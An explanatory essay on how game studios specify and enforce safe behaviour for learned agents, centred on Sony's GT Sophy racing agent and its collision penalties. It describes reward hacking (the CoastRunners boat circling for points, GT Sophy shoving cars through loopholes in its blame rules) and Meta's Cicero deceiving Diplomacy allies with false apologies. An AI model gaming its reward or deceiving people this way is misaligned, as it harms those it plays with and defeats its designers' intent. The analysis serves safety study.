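# Specifying and enforcing safe behaviour for learned agents that play with people in real time

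## Learned agents in games and the ways they can harm players

For most of the history of video games, designers wrote the behaviour of computer-controlled opponents, teammates and other characters by hand. A studio can now train them instead, by having a program play the game over and over and adjusting it towards whatever scores well. Sony's AI lab tested its racing agent, GT Sophy, against strong players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, just over a week before a July 2021 exhibition against some of the game's best drivers in the world. GT Sophy shoved cars out of its way and blocked too aggressively, and the testers warned that officials would throw it out of the exhibition for poor sportsmanship, according to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022).

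The lab fixed the worst of the problem in time, but it no longer concerns only a few champions at an exhibition, because anyone who buys Gran Turismo 7 can now race against GT Sophy. The agent became a permanent part of the commercial console game in November 2023, and version 3.0 followed in December 2025 (Sony AI, *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On*, 2026).

### How training works

An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. The agent GT Sophy was trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the set-up in enough detail to follow a single pass through the training loop.

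Ten times a second, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing its own speed, the load on each tyre, the positions and velocities of nearby cars, the shape of roughly the next six seconds of track, and whether it has touched another car. The policy, a neural network, turns the observation into an action, in this case one number for throttle or brake and one for steering. The game moves the cars accordingly. The reward function, a formula written by the designers, then scores the result, adding points for progress along the track and deducting points for things like hitting a wall.

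In the last step, the update, the observation, action and reward go into a store of past experience. A separate computer repeatedly draws batches from that store and adjusts the network slightly, so that actions likely to bring more reward later become more probable. The improved network periodically goes back to the PlayStations, and the driving continues. The agent learns without demonstrations of good laps. It drove for more than 45,000 hours before its lap times stopped improving.

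What the agent maximises is a running total that researchers call the return. Usually they discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Wurman and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.9896. At ten decisions a second, that halves the weight of a reward for every 6.6 seconds of delay, so a reward a minute away keeps about 0.2% of its weight. In racing, human referees called stewards review incidents and assign penalties, but a penalty that arrived a minute after a bump would barely change the discounted sum of rewards that the agent is trained to maximise.

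Agents train in episodes, which are stretches of play with a beginning and an end. GT Sophy's basic episodes lasted 150 seconds, or 1,500 decisions. The agent also needs an opponent, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, produced champion programs in Go but was inadequate on its own in racing. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself is badly prepared for that and runs into the back of the car. Sony's team had to train GT Sophy against older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers as well.

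A similar gap can open between training and deployment, when the finished agent meets players. Learning commonly stops before deployment. Dan Greenawalt, general manager of the rival Forza racing series, told *Edge* magazine, in an interview on Readly (2023), that his studio applied machine learning at "build time and not run time". Testers can examine exactly what will ship if the policy is frozen, but it won't adapt to a kind of player it never met in training, and the studio may first hear about that from complaints.

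### Reward hacking

An agent optimises the reward its designer wrote down. If that differs from what the designer meant, the agent may earn high reward in a way the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, went the wrong way and crashed into other boats, but still scored on average about 20% more than human players.

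*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, formally defines a reward function as hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward, meaning what the designer cares about. By that definition, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort the cases by where the fault lies. Sometimes the scoring is wrong, as in the lagoon, and the designer has to change what earns points. In other cases the scoring is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug or a missing rule, so the designer has to repair the game. They admit that the line between the two is fuzzy.

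The lagoon problem has a partial technical remedy. DeepMind (2020) points out that rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that each reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, so going round in a circle earns nothing. This removes the incentive to loop, but it doesn't help if the designer's measure of progress leaves out the other players.

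The CoastRunners agent hit boats that had no human players, but the same behaviour would harm players if people were in the game. Sony had roughly this problem with GT Sophy. The team tried to penalise only the collisions that its agent caused, but the agent kept finding ways to collide that the rules did not cover. Sony AI's later retrospective says GT Sophy crashed into opponents "on purpose", which seems imprecise. The agent earned points for track position and was not penalised for some kinds of contact, which explains the crashes without supposing a motive.

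### What real time adds

Racing is too fast for a supervisor to check every action before it takes effect, as one could in principle in a turn-based game. GT Sophy acts ten times a second, so four such agents make 24,000 decisions in a ten-minute race. Wurman and colleagues put its response time at about 23 to 30 milliseconds, including communication and computing. For professional athletes they give an "oft-quoted" figure of 200 to 250 milliseconds, a rule of thumb they didn't measure themselves. By the time a supervisor had noticed a car turning in on a rival, the agent would have issued two more commands.

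Slowing the agent's reactions would not let people keep up with it. The researchers retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds in its perception and tested it driving alone on one track, where every version still beat the best human lap times. A delayed agent also still acts ten times a second.

A person can't approve each action when the agent has only a tenth of a second to act, and a steward's penalty can't undo a collision. Safe behaviour therefore has to be in the policy before the race starts, or another piece of software has to check each action in whatever remains of that tenth of a second. People still do slower jobs, such as choosing which version of the agent to race and reviewing incidents.

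### The harms, and who suffers them

Some of the harms described below affect only the match, such as losing a race or an evening's fun. Others affect the player personally and last after the game is over. These call for more caution, because a studio can reasonably release a game, watch for spoiled races and patch the causes, but even one case of harm to a person may be too many.

The most visible harm is physical interference inside the game. Within a week of the launch of Forza Horizon 6 in May 2026, players were posting clips of one computer-controlled driver, bowie knife99, ramming them off the road. Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* rated it worse than griefers, people who spoil other people's games for fun. Gould, in *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*, describes videos of this driver and others pushing players into trees and landing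 on top of them. In July, the developer's release notes, Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Italian Exotics Release Notes* (2026), listed improvements to "reduce excessive AI collisions" at corner entries. These drivers may not be RL agents, but the harm to players is the same either way.

An agent that learns by imitating people can still behave badly. AI drivers in earlier Forza games learned from how real players drove, and enough of those players crashed into each other that the games needed a "Limit Aggression" switch, according to Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive*. The developers eventually removed the learning system.

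Ramming harms the match, but not everyone minds it. The Windows Central writer found bowie knife99 hilarious and hoped the studio would leave it alone, and some players started hunting it for revenge. A human bully is worse because the bullying is intentional, and I would guess most players would agree.

An unfair advantage also harms the match. In *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026), Playground Games reported players' complaints that its AI opponents were sometimes "too fast to compete with". Better information can matter as much as speed. GT Sophy receives the exact positions of cars behind it as clearly as those in front, while a human has to check the mirrors. Humans have some advantages too, since they can see the kerbs and change gear, and Wurman and colleagues aimed only for a contest that was "fair enough".

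An agent can also spoil a match, without doing harm beyond it, by playing too timidly or too erratically. When Sony's researchers trained a version of their racing agent with very large penalties for collisions, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone. It avoided collisions but didn't race anyone. Turn 10 Studios built its AI drivers' racing lines from thousands of simulated laps, but concedes in *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) that in traffic the drivers could collide, leave the track or do things no professional would do.

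An agent's speech can harm the player even if it doesn't affect the game. If a language model writes an innkeeper's lines, the innkeeper can use a slur or make a sexual remark, and the player may be a child.

Manipulation can cause harm within a game or outside it. Meta trained Cicero, its agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, to keep its messages consistent with its plans. According to an account reported by Dharna and colleagues, it still managed to manipulate players. When an honest message would have put it at a disadvantage, a filter blocked the message and Cicero went quiet. Afterwards it would often apologise to the ally it had let down, saying it had not seen the ally's message in time. Players tended to forgive it, at least the first time. Deceit is part of Diplomacy, so the harm there is slight and confined to the game. The same excuse would do harm outside the game if it came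 from a character that sells things to players or that a lonely player has come to depend on. Even without lying, a companion can foster this kind of unhealthy attachment by being so agreeable that the player neglects everyone else.

### Specifying and enforcing

Preventing any of these harms involves two separate tasks, specifying what behaviour is acceptable and enforcing it by making the agent comply. Enforcement can succeed even when the specification is wrong. The agent that parked at the roadside followed the rule "don't collide" very well, but that rule was the wrong standard.

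The right standard for contact is hard to write down. Racing rules tolerate a little accidental contact, and stewards consider context, such as how a bump affected the other car's race. GT Sophy received only a signal that contact had occurred, with no information about blame. Playground promised to reduce "excessive" collisions without specifying how many are too many.

Enforcing safe behaviour is also difficult because a reward function does not determine behaviour exactly. Wurman and colleagues found that policies saved at different points late in training, under the same reward, differed slightly. One might pass a little better but handle a tight sequence of corners a little worse. They had to test many policies and have people review the results before choosing one to race.

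Developers and researchers have taken four approaches to specifying how an agent should behave. Some argue that designers should write the tactics by hand, as explicit rules or decision trees, so that they can read what a character will do before it meets a player. Others would include good conduct in the reward function, so that the agent can learn to weigh it against winning. A third group would keep the limits outside the reward, either as a constraint on how often something may happen or as a shield, which checks actions at run time and blocks or replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. A fourth would rely on people to demonstrate, judge, correct or block behaviour, on the grounds that a person can often recognise bad sportsmanship without being able to define it.

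## The case for writing tactics by hand

Designers who write tactics by hand keep control over what their characters do, which matters as much for preventing harm as for telling a story. *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020) reports interviews with seventeen people who make game characters at large studios, small studios and research labs, seven of whom stressed this control.

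### Three ways to write a guard

Take a guard who patrols a warehouse, chases intruders and retreats when he is badly hurt. The simplest way to write him is as a finite state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for switching between them:

| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | sees the player | Chase |
| Chase | health falls below 30% | Retreat |
| Chase | hasn't seen the player for ten seconds | Patrol |
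| Retreat | health recovers to 60% | Patrol |

The guard is in one state at a time, and the game checks only the rows for that state. The gap between 30% and 60% is there because, with a single threshold, a guard whose health hovered around it would keep switching between running at the player and running away. Isla (2005), in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, calls this "dithering".

The table has no rule for a retreating guard who ends up in a corner. The designer can add a Fight state, but then has to decide, for every other state, whether it should lead to Fight and back. Three states allow up to six transitions, and ten allow up to ninety. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes this problem in Monolith's spy game *No One Lives Forever 2*. Late in development, the team wanted characters to turn on the lights when they entered a dark room, and had to revisit the state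 machine inside every goal a character could have.

A behaviour tree gets rid of most of those transitions. Isla, who programmed the characters in the shooter Halo 2, describes its commonest form as a list in order of priority:

1. If health is low, retreat.
2. If the player is in sight, chase.
3. Otherwise, patrol.

The game runs down the list many times a second and picks the first line whose condition holds. A wounded guard therefore stops chasing and retreats, even though nobody wrote a rule for switching from Chase to Retreat. Any line can contain its own list, which makes the structure a tree. "Retreat" might contain "run to cover if there is any" and, below that, "turn and fight", so handling a cornered guard now takes the designer one line.

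Programmers add exceptions the same way. Halo 2's characters should normally fight before they climb into a nearby vehicle, unless the player is already in it. The studio, Bungie, left the fighting code alone and put a separate entry above it, which checks whether the player is in a vehicle and points to the existing behaviour for getting in. One of Isla's design principles was "Value explicitness above all other things".

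A goal planner leaves more to the game. The designer supplies goals and actions, and the game searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Suppose the guard wants to catch a player who is hiding in an office (the costs here are made up):

| Action | What must be true first | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | no failed attempt so far | guard is in the office | 1 |
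| Kick the door in | no failed attempt so far | guard is in the office | 3 |
| Dive through the window | there is a window | guard is in the office | 5 |
| Grab the player | guard is in the office | guard has the player | 1 |

The plan with the lowest total weight, 2, is to open the door and grab the player. If the player leans on the door, the attempt fails, the game records the failure, and a new search returns kicking the door in, with a total weight of 4. If that fails too, the guard goes through the window, with a total weight of 6. Orkin, who worked on the shooter F.E.A.R., reports that its soldiers did the same when a player held a door shut. To make the guard retreat, the designer adds actions such as running to cover and a goal of being safe, which outranks catching the player once the guard is hurt.

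Orkin also gave the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy, to a soldier, an assassin and a rat. The soldier opened fire, and the assassin jumped down from a wall to attack with his fists. The rat had no attack action, so the search found no way to kill anyone and the rat just patrolled. This is useful for safety because a character can't take any action outside its set, whatever its goals are.

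Planners make it harder to foresee what characters will do with the actions they have. Players of F.E.A.R. saw soldiers flank them, but nobody had written a flanking behaviour. A soldier who lost his cover went to the only other cover he was aware of, and if a wall was in the way, the route around it could bring him out at the player's side.

### Rules and trained policies compared

If a guard controlled by a hand-written behaviour tree chases a player who has surrendered, someone can open the tree, find the line that allowed it and see who wrote it. A trained policy has no such line, because every number in its neural network can contribute to every action. Jacob and colleagues interviewed RL creators, three of whom said it was hard to predict an agent's behaviour from its training graphs. One had learned to distrust very high returns because they could mean the agent was reward hacking.

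Rules are also easier to test one at a time. A tester can set the guard's health to 29%, put him in front of the player, and see whether he runs. The same test works on a trained policy, but if the policy passes, the tester still knows little about what the guard will do at 28%, or with a second guard in the room. Anyone who reads the rule can see that only his health matters.

Designers can also forbid things outright. Halo 2 had "styles", which were lists of allowed and disallowed behaviours, and the noncombatant style ruled out every combat behaviour. A character in that style won't attack however the battle goes, whereas a penalty in a reward function only makes attacking less worthwhile. A bad style could leave a character with nothing it was allowed to do, so Bungie kept a small library of them, and both the lead designer and the AI programmer had to approve each one. I think the best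 argument for writing tactics by hand is that approvers can read exactly what they are approving, whereas a person who approves a trained policy can only vouch for the tests they ran. If a noncombatant shoots someone, the studio knows who approved the style and what they read.

Hand-written tactics are also easier to patch. Changing one line of a behaviour tree usually leaves the rest of the character alone, but retraining can change anything. GT Sophy's skills shifted between saved versions even when its reward stayed the same. A studio that retrains an agent to stop it ramming people therefore has to check everything else again, and one engineer told Jacob and colleagues that evaluating each new iteration by hand was tedious. Training was also slow, because the same engineer's agent at first collected five samples of experience a second, so a single experiment would have taken a couple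 of weeks. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) points out that games in production change constantly, which forces more retraining.

Hand-coded characters lose some of these advantages as they become more complex. Isla estimated that three adjustable numbers for each of about 115 behaviours, across about 30 types of character, would total 10,350. Bungie reduced this by letting each character inherit most of its settings from a more general one. An engineer in the interviews tuned a utility system, which scores every option and picks the highest. The engineer warned that changing one number without its counterpart leads to "dangerous behaviour accidentally very quickly".

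Hand-written rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. One studio in the interviews put a huge boss monster on a map built for small creatures. The monster couldn't reach the player, so it stood still until the team wrote a special script that made it back away and lure the player out. That failure was boring but harmless. Other failures are harmful. For example, a driver with a rule for following the racing line and no rule about other cars will drive straight into any car on that line. A trained policy may handle a new situation better than these rules did, or it may fail, as agents trained only by self-play do when a human driver brakes early, and nobody can tell which will happen by reading the policy.

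Predictable characters are easier to exploit, and designers partly want that. Isla wanted players to be able to explain what they saw, such as that a small alien ran away because they had drawn a sword, then fought because they had cornered it. In *Bungie On Eight Years Of Halo AI*, Kumar (2008) reports that Isla recommended enemies that make "smart mistakes", which give the player an opening. A designer told Jacob and colleagues that an enemy's job is to die convincingly, so the player must be able to see its moves coming. Some of this clarity is staged. In F.E.A.R., the last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements. The game has no mechanism for sending any, but players assume that the next enemies they meet are the ones he called.

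A studio that trains a character still has to express what it wants as a reward function. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* shows how awkward this can be, even for an agent that only has to walk round two walls. When rewarded for reaching the goal quickly, the agent scraped along the walls. When the researchers added too large a penalty for being near a wall, it swung much too wide. They wanted a natural-looking path, which is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. Most game developers also lack the expertise to write good reward functions, according to *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*, which is about agents that test games.

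The interviews are a small sample from 2020, and the people from research labs were making demonstrations rather than commercial games. I expect the complaints about slow training are more out of date than the complaints about control.

### Arc Raiders

Arc Raiders, a shooter by Embark Studios, uses both machine learning and hand-written behaviour in the same enemies. Many players came to believe that the large robots they fight were studying their habits. Virgil Watkins, the design director, denied this in PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*. Machine learning, he said, is "literally only for teaching them to walk and navigate the environment", and Embark's staff write the attacks and other behaviour.

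Martin Singh-Blom, who leads machine learning research at Embark, explains in 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI* how control of a robot is split between a behaviour tree and a trained system. The behaviour tree might send the robot forward, and if a box is in the way, the trained system determines whether the robot goes over it or around it. Embark trains only the robots with legs, because it found no other method that worked for them. The flying drones use ordinary control systems.

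Embark needed a flexible system because everything in the game obeys simulated physics, and a shot or an explosion can knock a robot off its path. The studio tried more traditional scripted behaviour, but it broke as soon as something pushed a robot. Training took five to ten people several years, and the studio almost cut the system more than once.

The robots don't learn from players during matches. Instead, Embark's developers change them after watching clips that players post and picking out something they like or a hiding place that is too safe. After one clip showed a Leaper, a jumping robot, failing to follow a player through a tunnel, the team worked on how well the robots perceive their surroundings, according to PlayCentral's *So wird die KI klüger ohne Echtzeit-Lernen aus eurem Spielstil*. When a change needs training, the developers build practice scenarios with randomly placed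 objects so that the new skill doesn't depend on one layout.

This division seems sensible for safety, since a mistake in walking usually means a stumble, while a mistake in choosing targets could mean hounding one player. But movement and attack aren't perfectly separate. Embark's staff once saw a Leaper inside a dome that they didn't know it could enter, and anyone sheltering there would have been in danger. The abstract of the conference talk *Learning to Move* (Singh-Blom, 2026) lists fighting among the things the robots learned, though in the interview Singh-Blom says they learned strictly locomotion. He also hopes to let the trained models make more decisions as they improve, such as whether to squeeze through a gap. Embark writes its tactics by hand because that works today, and doesn't seem to treat it as a principle.

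### Which teammate people prefer

Designers claim that people like characters they can understand. The best test of this claim that compares a learned character with a hand-coded one uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Two players try to build five piles of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Each can see the other's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Hanabi is turn-based, so it does not test reflexes, but playing it well depends heavily on working out what a partner means.

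Learned agents had a poor record with unfamiliar partners. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), some of them could compete with hand-coded bots and others did much worse. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the teams scored barely above zero. An agent that trains with copies of itself can develop conventions that a stranger has no way of knowing, such as a colour hint that means "throw away your fifth card".

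In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) tested Other-Play, a learned agent whose training was meant to prevent such conventions. They compared it with SmartBot, the best rule-based player at the time. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent, in varying order, without knowing which was which.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants preferred SmartBot. They favoured it on seven of the eight questions that compared the two directly, including which partner they trusted, understood and wanted to play with. Answers to the eighth, about mental workload, favoured neither partner, partly because some participants had given up on Other-Play and stopped making an effort. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

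Three participants scored 24 in a game with Other-Play and still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 experienced players judged Other-Play especially harshly. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* says that people "consistently hated" playing with it. That overstates the result, because the ten novices rated the two partners about equally after each game.

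The experiment compared only one agent of each kind, so it couldn't show that rules beat learning in general, and a larger experiment suggests that they don't. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two partners from a pool of eight. Some of the highest ratings for teamwork went to Off-Belief agents, which are learned agents whose training starts from the information in the game and not from conventions, and they did better than the rule-based agents. SmartBot and Other-Play got similar ratings this time, and the surplus of experienced players in 2021 may explain why the earlier result was different.

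In the larger study, the correlation between a team's score and its rating was only 0.20, leaving out an agent that played at random. Obvious blunders seemed to matter more to people. On the fitted line, an agent's rating was about 9 points lower, out of 35, for each additional percentage point in how often it discarded a card it should have known it could play. The agents rarely did this, so the exact figure is uncertain, but clicks on a button for "questionable" moves showed the same pattern. People seem to want a partner whose moves make sense to them. Writing the rules by hand is one way to get that, and the Off-Belief agents show that training can do it too.

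### What rules leave out

DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) makes the most sweeping objection to hand-written tactics. It says most AI researchers now believe that nobody can write code that captures the nuances of "situated interactions", meaning exchanges that depend on where people are and what they are doing. Its example is the request "Put the ball close to the box". The ball would arguably be closest inside the box, but the speaker probably wants it beside the box. A programmer could write a rule for that request, but would have to keep adding rules endlessly for others. DeepMind's team trained its agents on human demonstrations and judgements instead.

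DeepMind cites no survey to support its claim about what most researchers believe. Its argument is also much stronger for a teammate who takes spoken requests than for a guard with three behaviours. Opponents can fall between the two. Whether an overtaking move is fair depends on the speed and position of every car nearby, and GT Sophy learned to overtake by training.

Players complain that scripted opponents are often weak or repetitive. Designers sometimes make up for weak tactics by letting the computer cheat. In the strategy game Warcraft III, the opponent on the "insane" setting sees the whole map and collects double income. In *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop*, Voss (2026) reports that a learned agent trained on one desktop computer still beat this opponent in 90% of games. A studio with an agent that good could stop giving the computer an unfair advantage over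 human players.

But few players need an opponent that beats them nearly every time. In the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds, the developers added bots that were deliberately a little worse than the average human player. Players then spent about 50% more time in the game and played 28% more matches with friends, according to a study described in Chip.pl's *Wpuścili boty między graczy. Wynik zaskoczył nawet badaczy* (2026). They knew that some opponents might be bots, but the game didn't tell them which, and some players might well object to not being told. It is also hard to make a bot play badly in a believable way. Two of the engineers whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed said that a good bot for novices was harder to design than one for experienced players.

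Commercial games that use learned tactics are still rare. Gran Turismo 7 is the clearest example. *Sony’s AI Patent Could Make PlayStation Bosses Learn How You Play* (Harper, 2026) describes a patent on enemies that use machine learning, but a patent doesn't show that any released game uses them. ChoomBattler, a fan-made online version of a Cyberpunk card game, has a self-taught bot that wins about 97% of its matches. PlayGround.ru's *Нейросеть стала финальным боссом игры* reports that the site's creators took the bot off the leaderboard and made it a "final boss" that players can choose to face in unranked matches.

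Racing may have gone first because its developers can't easily separate movement from tactics the way Embark did. A robot can learn to walk while a designer decides whom it attacks. In a race, braking late to pass someone is both movement and an attack, so an agent that learns to drive among other cars also learns how to treat their drivers.

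## The case for putting good conduct into the reward

A racing driver has to risk some contact to win, but too much risk causes crashes, so a good driver decides each time whether a gap is worth going for. The main argument for putting good conduct into the reward is that an agent can learn to make the same decision if it earns points for gaining ground and loses them for contact. The designers only have to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of contact, and the agent learns through training how to act in each arrangement of cars on each corner. Because this behaviour is part of the policy, the agent needs no extra time during a race to check its own actions.

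In October 2021, at the second of two exhibitions against top players, a GT Sophy car tried to pass a rival on the outside, pulled back to avoid a possible collision, and passed cleanly later. No engineer had written a rule for abandoning a pass, and Sony AI cites the episode as an example of the agent's improved etiquette.

### What GT Sophy gained and lost points for

GT Sophy's reward for each action was a weighted sum of several components. Wurman and colleagues tuned a separate set of weights by hand for each of the exhibition's three tracks.

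The basic component is course progress, the distance in metres that the car has advanced along the centre line of the track:

$$R_{\text{progress}} = \ell' - \ell$$

Here ℓ is the car's position before the action and ℓ′ is its position afterwards. A car travelling at 180 km/h earned 5 points per decision, before weighting. The agent earned nothing for progress while it was off the course, which reduced its incentive to cut corners. It also lost points for time spent off the course or against a wall, and lost more at higher speeds. On two of the tracks, it lost points when its tyres slipped sideways.

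Progress alone didn't produce racing. If the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect points without risking a crash. The team therefore added a passing bonus:

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (d_i - d_i')$$

The distance to opponent *i* along the centre line is *d*, which is positive if the opponent is ahead and negative if behind. The sum includes only opponents who are less than 20 metres behind the agent or less than 40 metres ahead of it, either before or after the action. If the agent closes a gap from 10 metres to 8, it gains 2 points, and if the opponent takes those 2 metres back, the agent loses 2 points. Because these gains and losses cancel, the agent can't collect points forever by repeatedly passing a car and dropping back, the way OpenAI's boat did by repeatedly hitting its targets. The possible loss also gives the agent a reason to defend its place,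 which can lead to blocking.

The other three components are penalties for contact. The simplest is the any-collision penalty, which ignores fault:

$$R_{\text{any}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the agent is in contact with another car} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rear-end penalty applies when the agent touches a car in front of it, and depends on the difference between the two cars' velocities:

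$$R_{\text{rear}} = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cars hit from behind}} \lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}_i \rVert^2$$

Because the difference in speed is squared, running into a car while going 10 metres per second faster than it brings a penalty 25 times as large as doing so at 2 metres per second faster.

The unsporting-collision penalty is a yes-or-no penalty like the first:

$$R_{\text{unsporting}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the collision looks like the agent's fault} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

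On a straight, a collision counts as looking like the agent's fault if the agent rear-ended or sideswiped another car. In a bend, every collision counts unless the other car rear-ended the agent. The team used this penalty only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where the cars can exceed 300 km/h. Collisions were especially hard to avoid there, and just raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid.

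### How Sony arrived at these penalties

In Sony's first tests against Polyphony Digital's drivers, the agents lost points for every collision, including those caused by other people's mistakes. Staying away from everyone was a sensible way to protect their score, so they braked when someone passed them and sometimes gave way when another car merely came near. Opponents who noticed this could have exploited it by driving at them. The team deliberately exaggerated the effect in the agent that parked at the roadside, to show it clearly.

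The obvious remedy was to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. The team considered training a classifier to predict which car was to blame, but Sony AI says there were too few labelled collisions to train one. The researchers then wrote rules for assigning blame, based on the examples they had and on conversations with stewards. The agent kept finding gaps in these rules, which led to the shoving in the test just over a week before the July exhibition.

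The changes in that last week combined the two ideas. A small penalty for every kind of contact closed the loopholes. The rear-end and unsporting-collision penalties then punished the clearer offences more heavily, without a blanket penalty so large that the agent would keep away from everyone.

But the first agents had become timid under a penalty for any collision, and it isn't obvious why the later ones didn't. Sony AI credits improvements since the first tests in the agent's driving skill and in the opponents it trained against.

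### When an overtaking attempt pays

This illustrative example uses the reward weights of a later agent, described in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025). The agent was trained to drive from camera images, with a reward modelled on GT Sophy's. It earns 1 point per metre of progress and 3 points per metre gained on a nearby opponent. It loses 6 points for any contact, plus half the square of the difference in speed.

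Suppose the agent is 10 metres behind a slower car and could finish a pass 10 metres ahead of it. It would gain 20 metres on the opponent, worth 60 points, and travel 20 metres further than if it had stayed behind, worth another 20. A clean pass is therefore worth 80 points. If there is a probability *p* of a contact that ruins the attempt and costs *C* points, the attempt is worth this much on average:

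$$(1-p) \times 80 - p \times C$$

This is positive when *p* is below 80/(80 + *C*). If the agent gets past despite the contact, for example by shoving the other car aside, it keeps the 80 points, and the attempt is worthwhile when *p* is below 80/*C*.

| Penalty for the contact | Highest risk worth taking if contact ruins the pass | Highest risk worth taking if the pass succeeds anyway |
|---|---|---|
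| 6 (a light touch) | 93% | any risk |
| 56 (hitting a car at 10 m/s faster) | 59% | any risk |
| 320 | 20% | 25% |
| 1,520 | 5% | 5.3% |

The example leaves out discounting and assumes that contact lasts for only one decision. It also leaves out the ground a car loses when a collision knocks it off its line, which can reduce the reward by far more than the penalty does. A real agent with these weights would be more careful than the first two rows suggest.

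Even so, the last column shows why an agent might ram people. If shoving a car aside reliably wins the place, it is worthwhile whenever the penalty is below 80 points, even when contact is certain. A gap in the rules about blame reduces the penalty to zero.

The bottom row shows why an agent might drive timidly. If the penalty for a collision is 1,520 points, an agent that would hit the other car in one attempt out of ten should never try to pass. If it learns to drive well enough to hit the car only once in fifty attempts, passing becomes worthwhile under the same penalty. So a penalty for any collision may suit a skilful agent even if it makes a clumsy one avoid passing, which fits what happened at Sony.

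### Skill and training opponents

Part of the improvement in skill came from how the agent perceived other cars. Sony first tried virtual rays that measured the distance to the nearest car in each direction. These left blind spots between the rays and didn't directly show how fast the other cars were moving. An agent that can't tell that the car ahead is slowing down will run into it however large the penalty. The next version divided the area around the agent into a grid, but the agent could see only one car per cell, and its assessment could jump when a car crossed between cells. The team settled on two lists of nearby cars, one for those ahead and one for those behind, with the position and movement of each.

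Larger networks, a better learning algorithm and practice in rare situations also helped. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a slingshot pass, in which a driver picks up speed in the low-drag air behind another car and then pulls out. This may happen only a few times in a race, or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right during training, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can defeat it by driving on the left. With advice from a retired competitive Gran Turismo driver, the team set up many variations of these rare situations. When an agent lost control during an evaluation, they also saved the position from just before the mistake and had it practise from there.

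The October agent could drive close to people without running into them. Sony AI shows this with a snapshot of GT Sophy beside an opponent on a straight. Moving GT Sophy's car closer to the opponent in the snapshot sharply lowers the network's value estimate for steering into the opponent, while its estimate for driving straight ahead stays high.

The opponents used in training had a large effect on how cleanly the agents raced. Sony trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then entered them in four-against-four races at Sarthe against the October version of GT Sophy. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that might earn a penalty.

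- Agents that had trained only against the game's built-in drivers scored moderately and were responsible for many collisions. The built-in drivers all behaved too similarly to prepare them for anyone else.
- Agents that had trained against aggressive, accident-prone agents avoided other cars and weren't very competitive.
- Agents that had trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents did best on both measures.

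In the overtaking example, aggressive opponents make contact more likely whatever the agent does, so it learns that passing isn't worth the risk. All three groups had the same reward function, so a studio that copied Sony's penalties but not its training opponents could still end up with a reckless or timid agent.

The penalties were necessary too. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of them and retrained, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The collision counts in both experiments come from races between agents, so they are weak evidence of how often the same agents would hit human drivers' cars. The test drivers' and stewards' judgments are better evidence of that.

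### Choosing which agent to race

Even after all this, the team didn't simply race the last policy that training produced. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the research, they told reviewers that the final policy was usually not the best.

The team saved thousands of policies. Software first discarded those with poor combinations of lap time, collisions and time off the course. The rest were given fixed tests of pace and particular skills, such as starting a race. A human committee then looked at the rankings, plots and videos and picked a few policies that seemed competitive and well behaved. These raced one another in a tournament, and the committee chose those that seemed most likely to win without penalties. Finally, test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the remaining candidates, and the team took their impressions into account.

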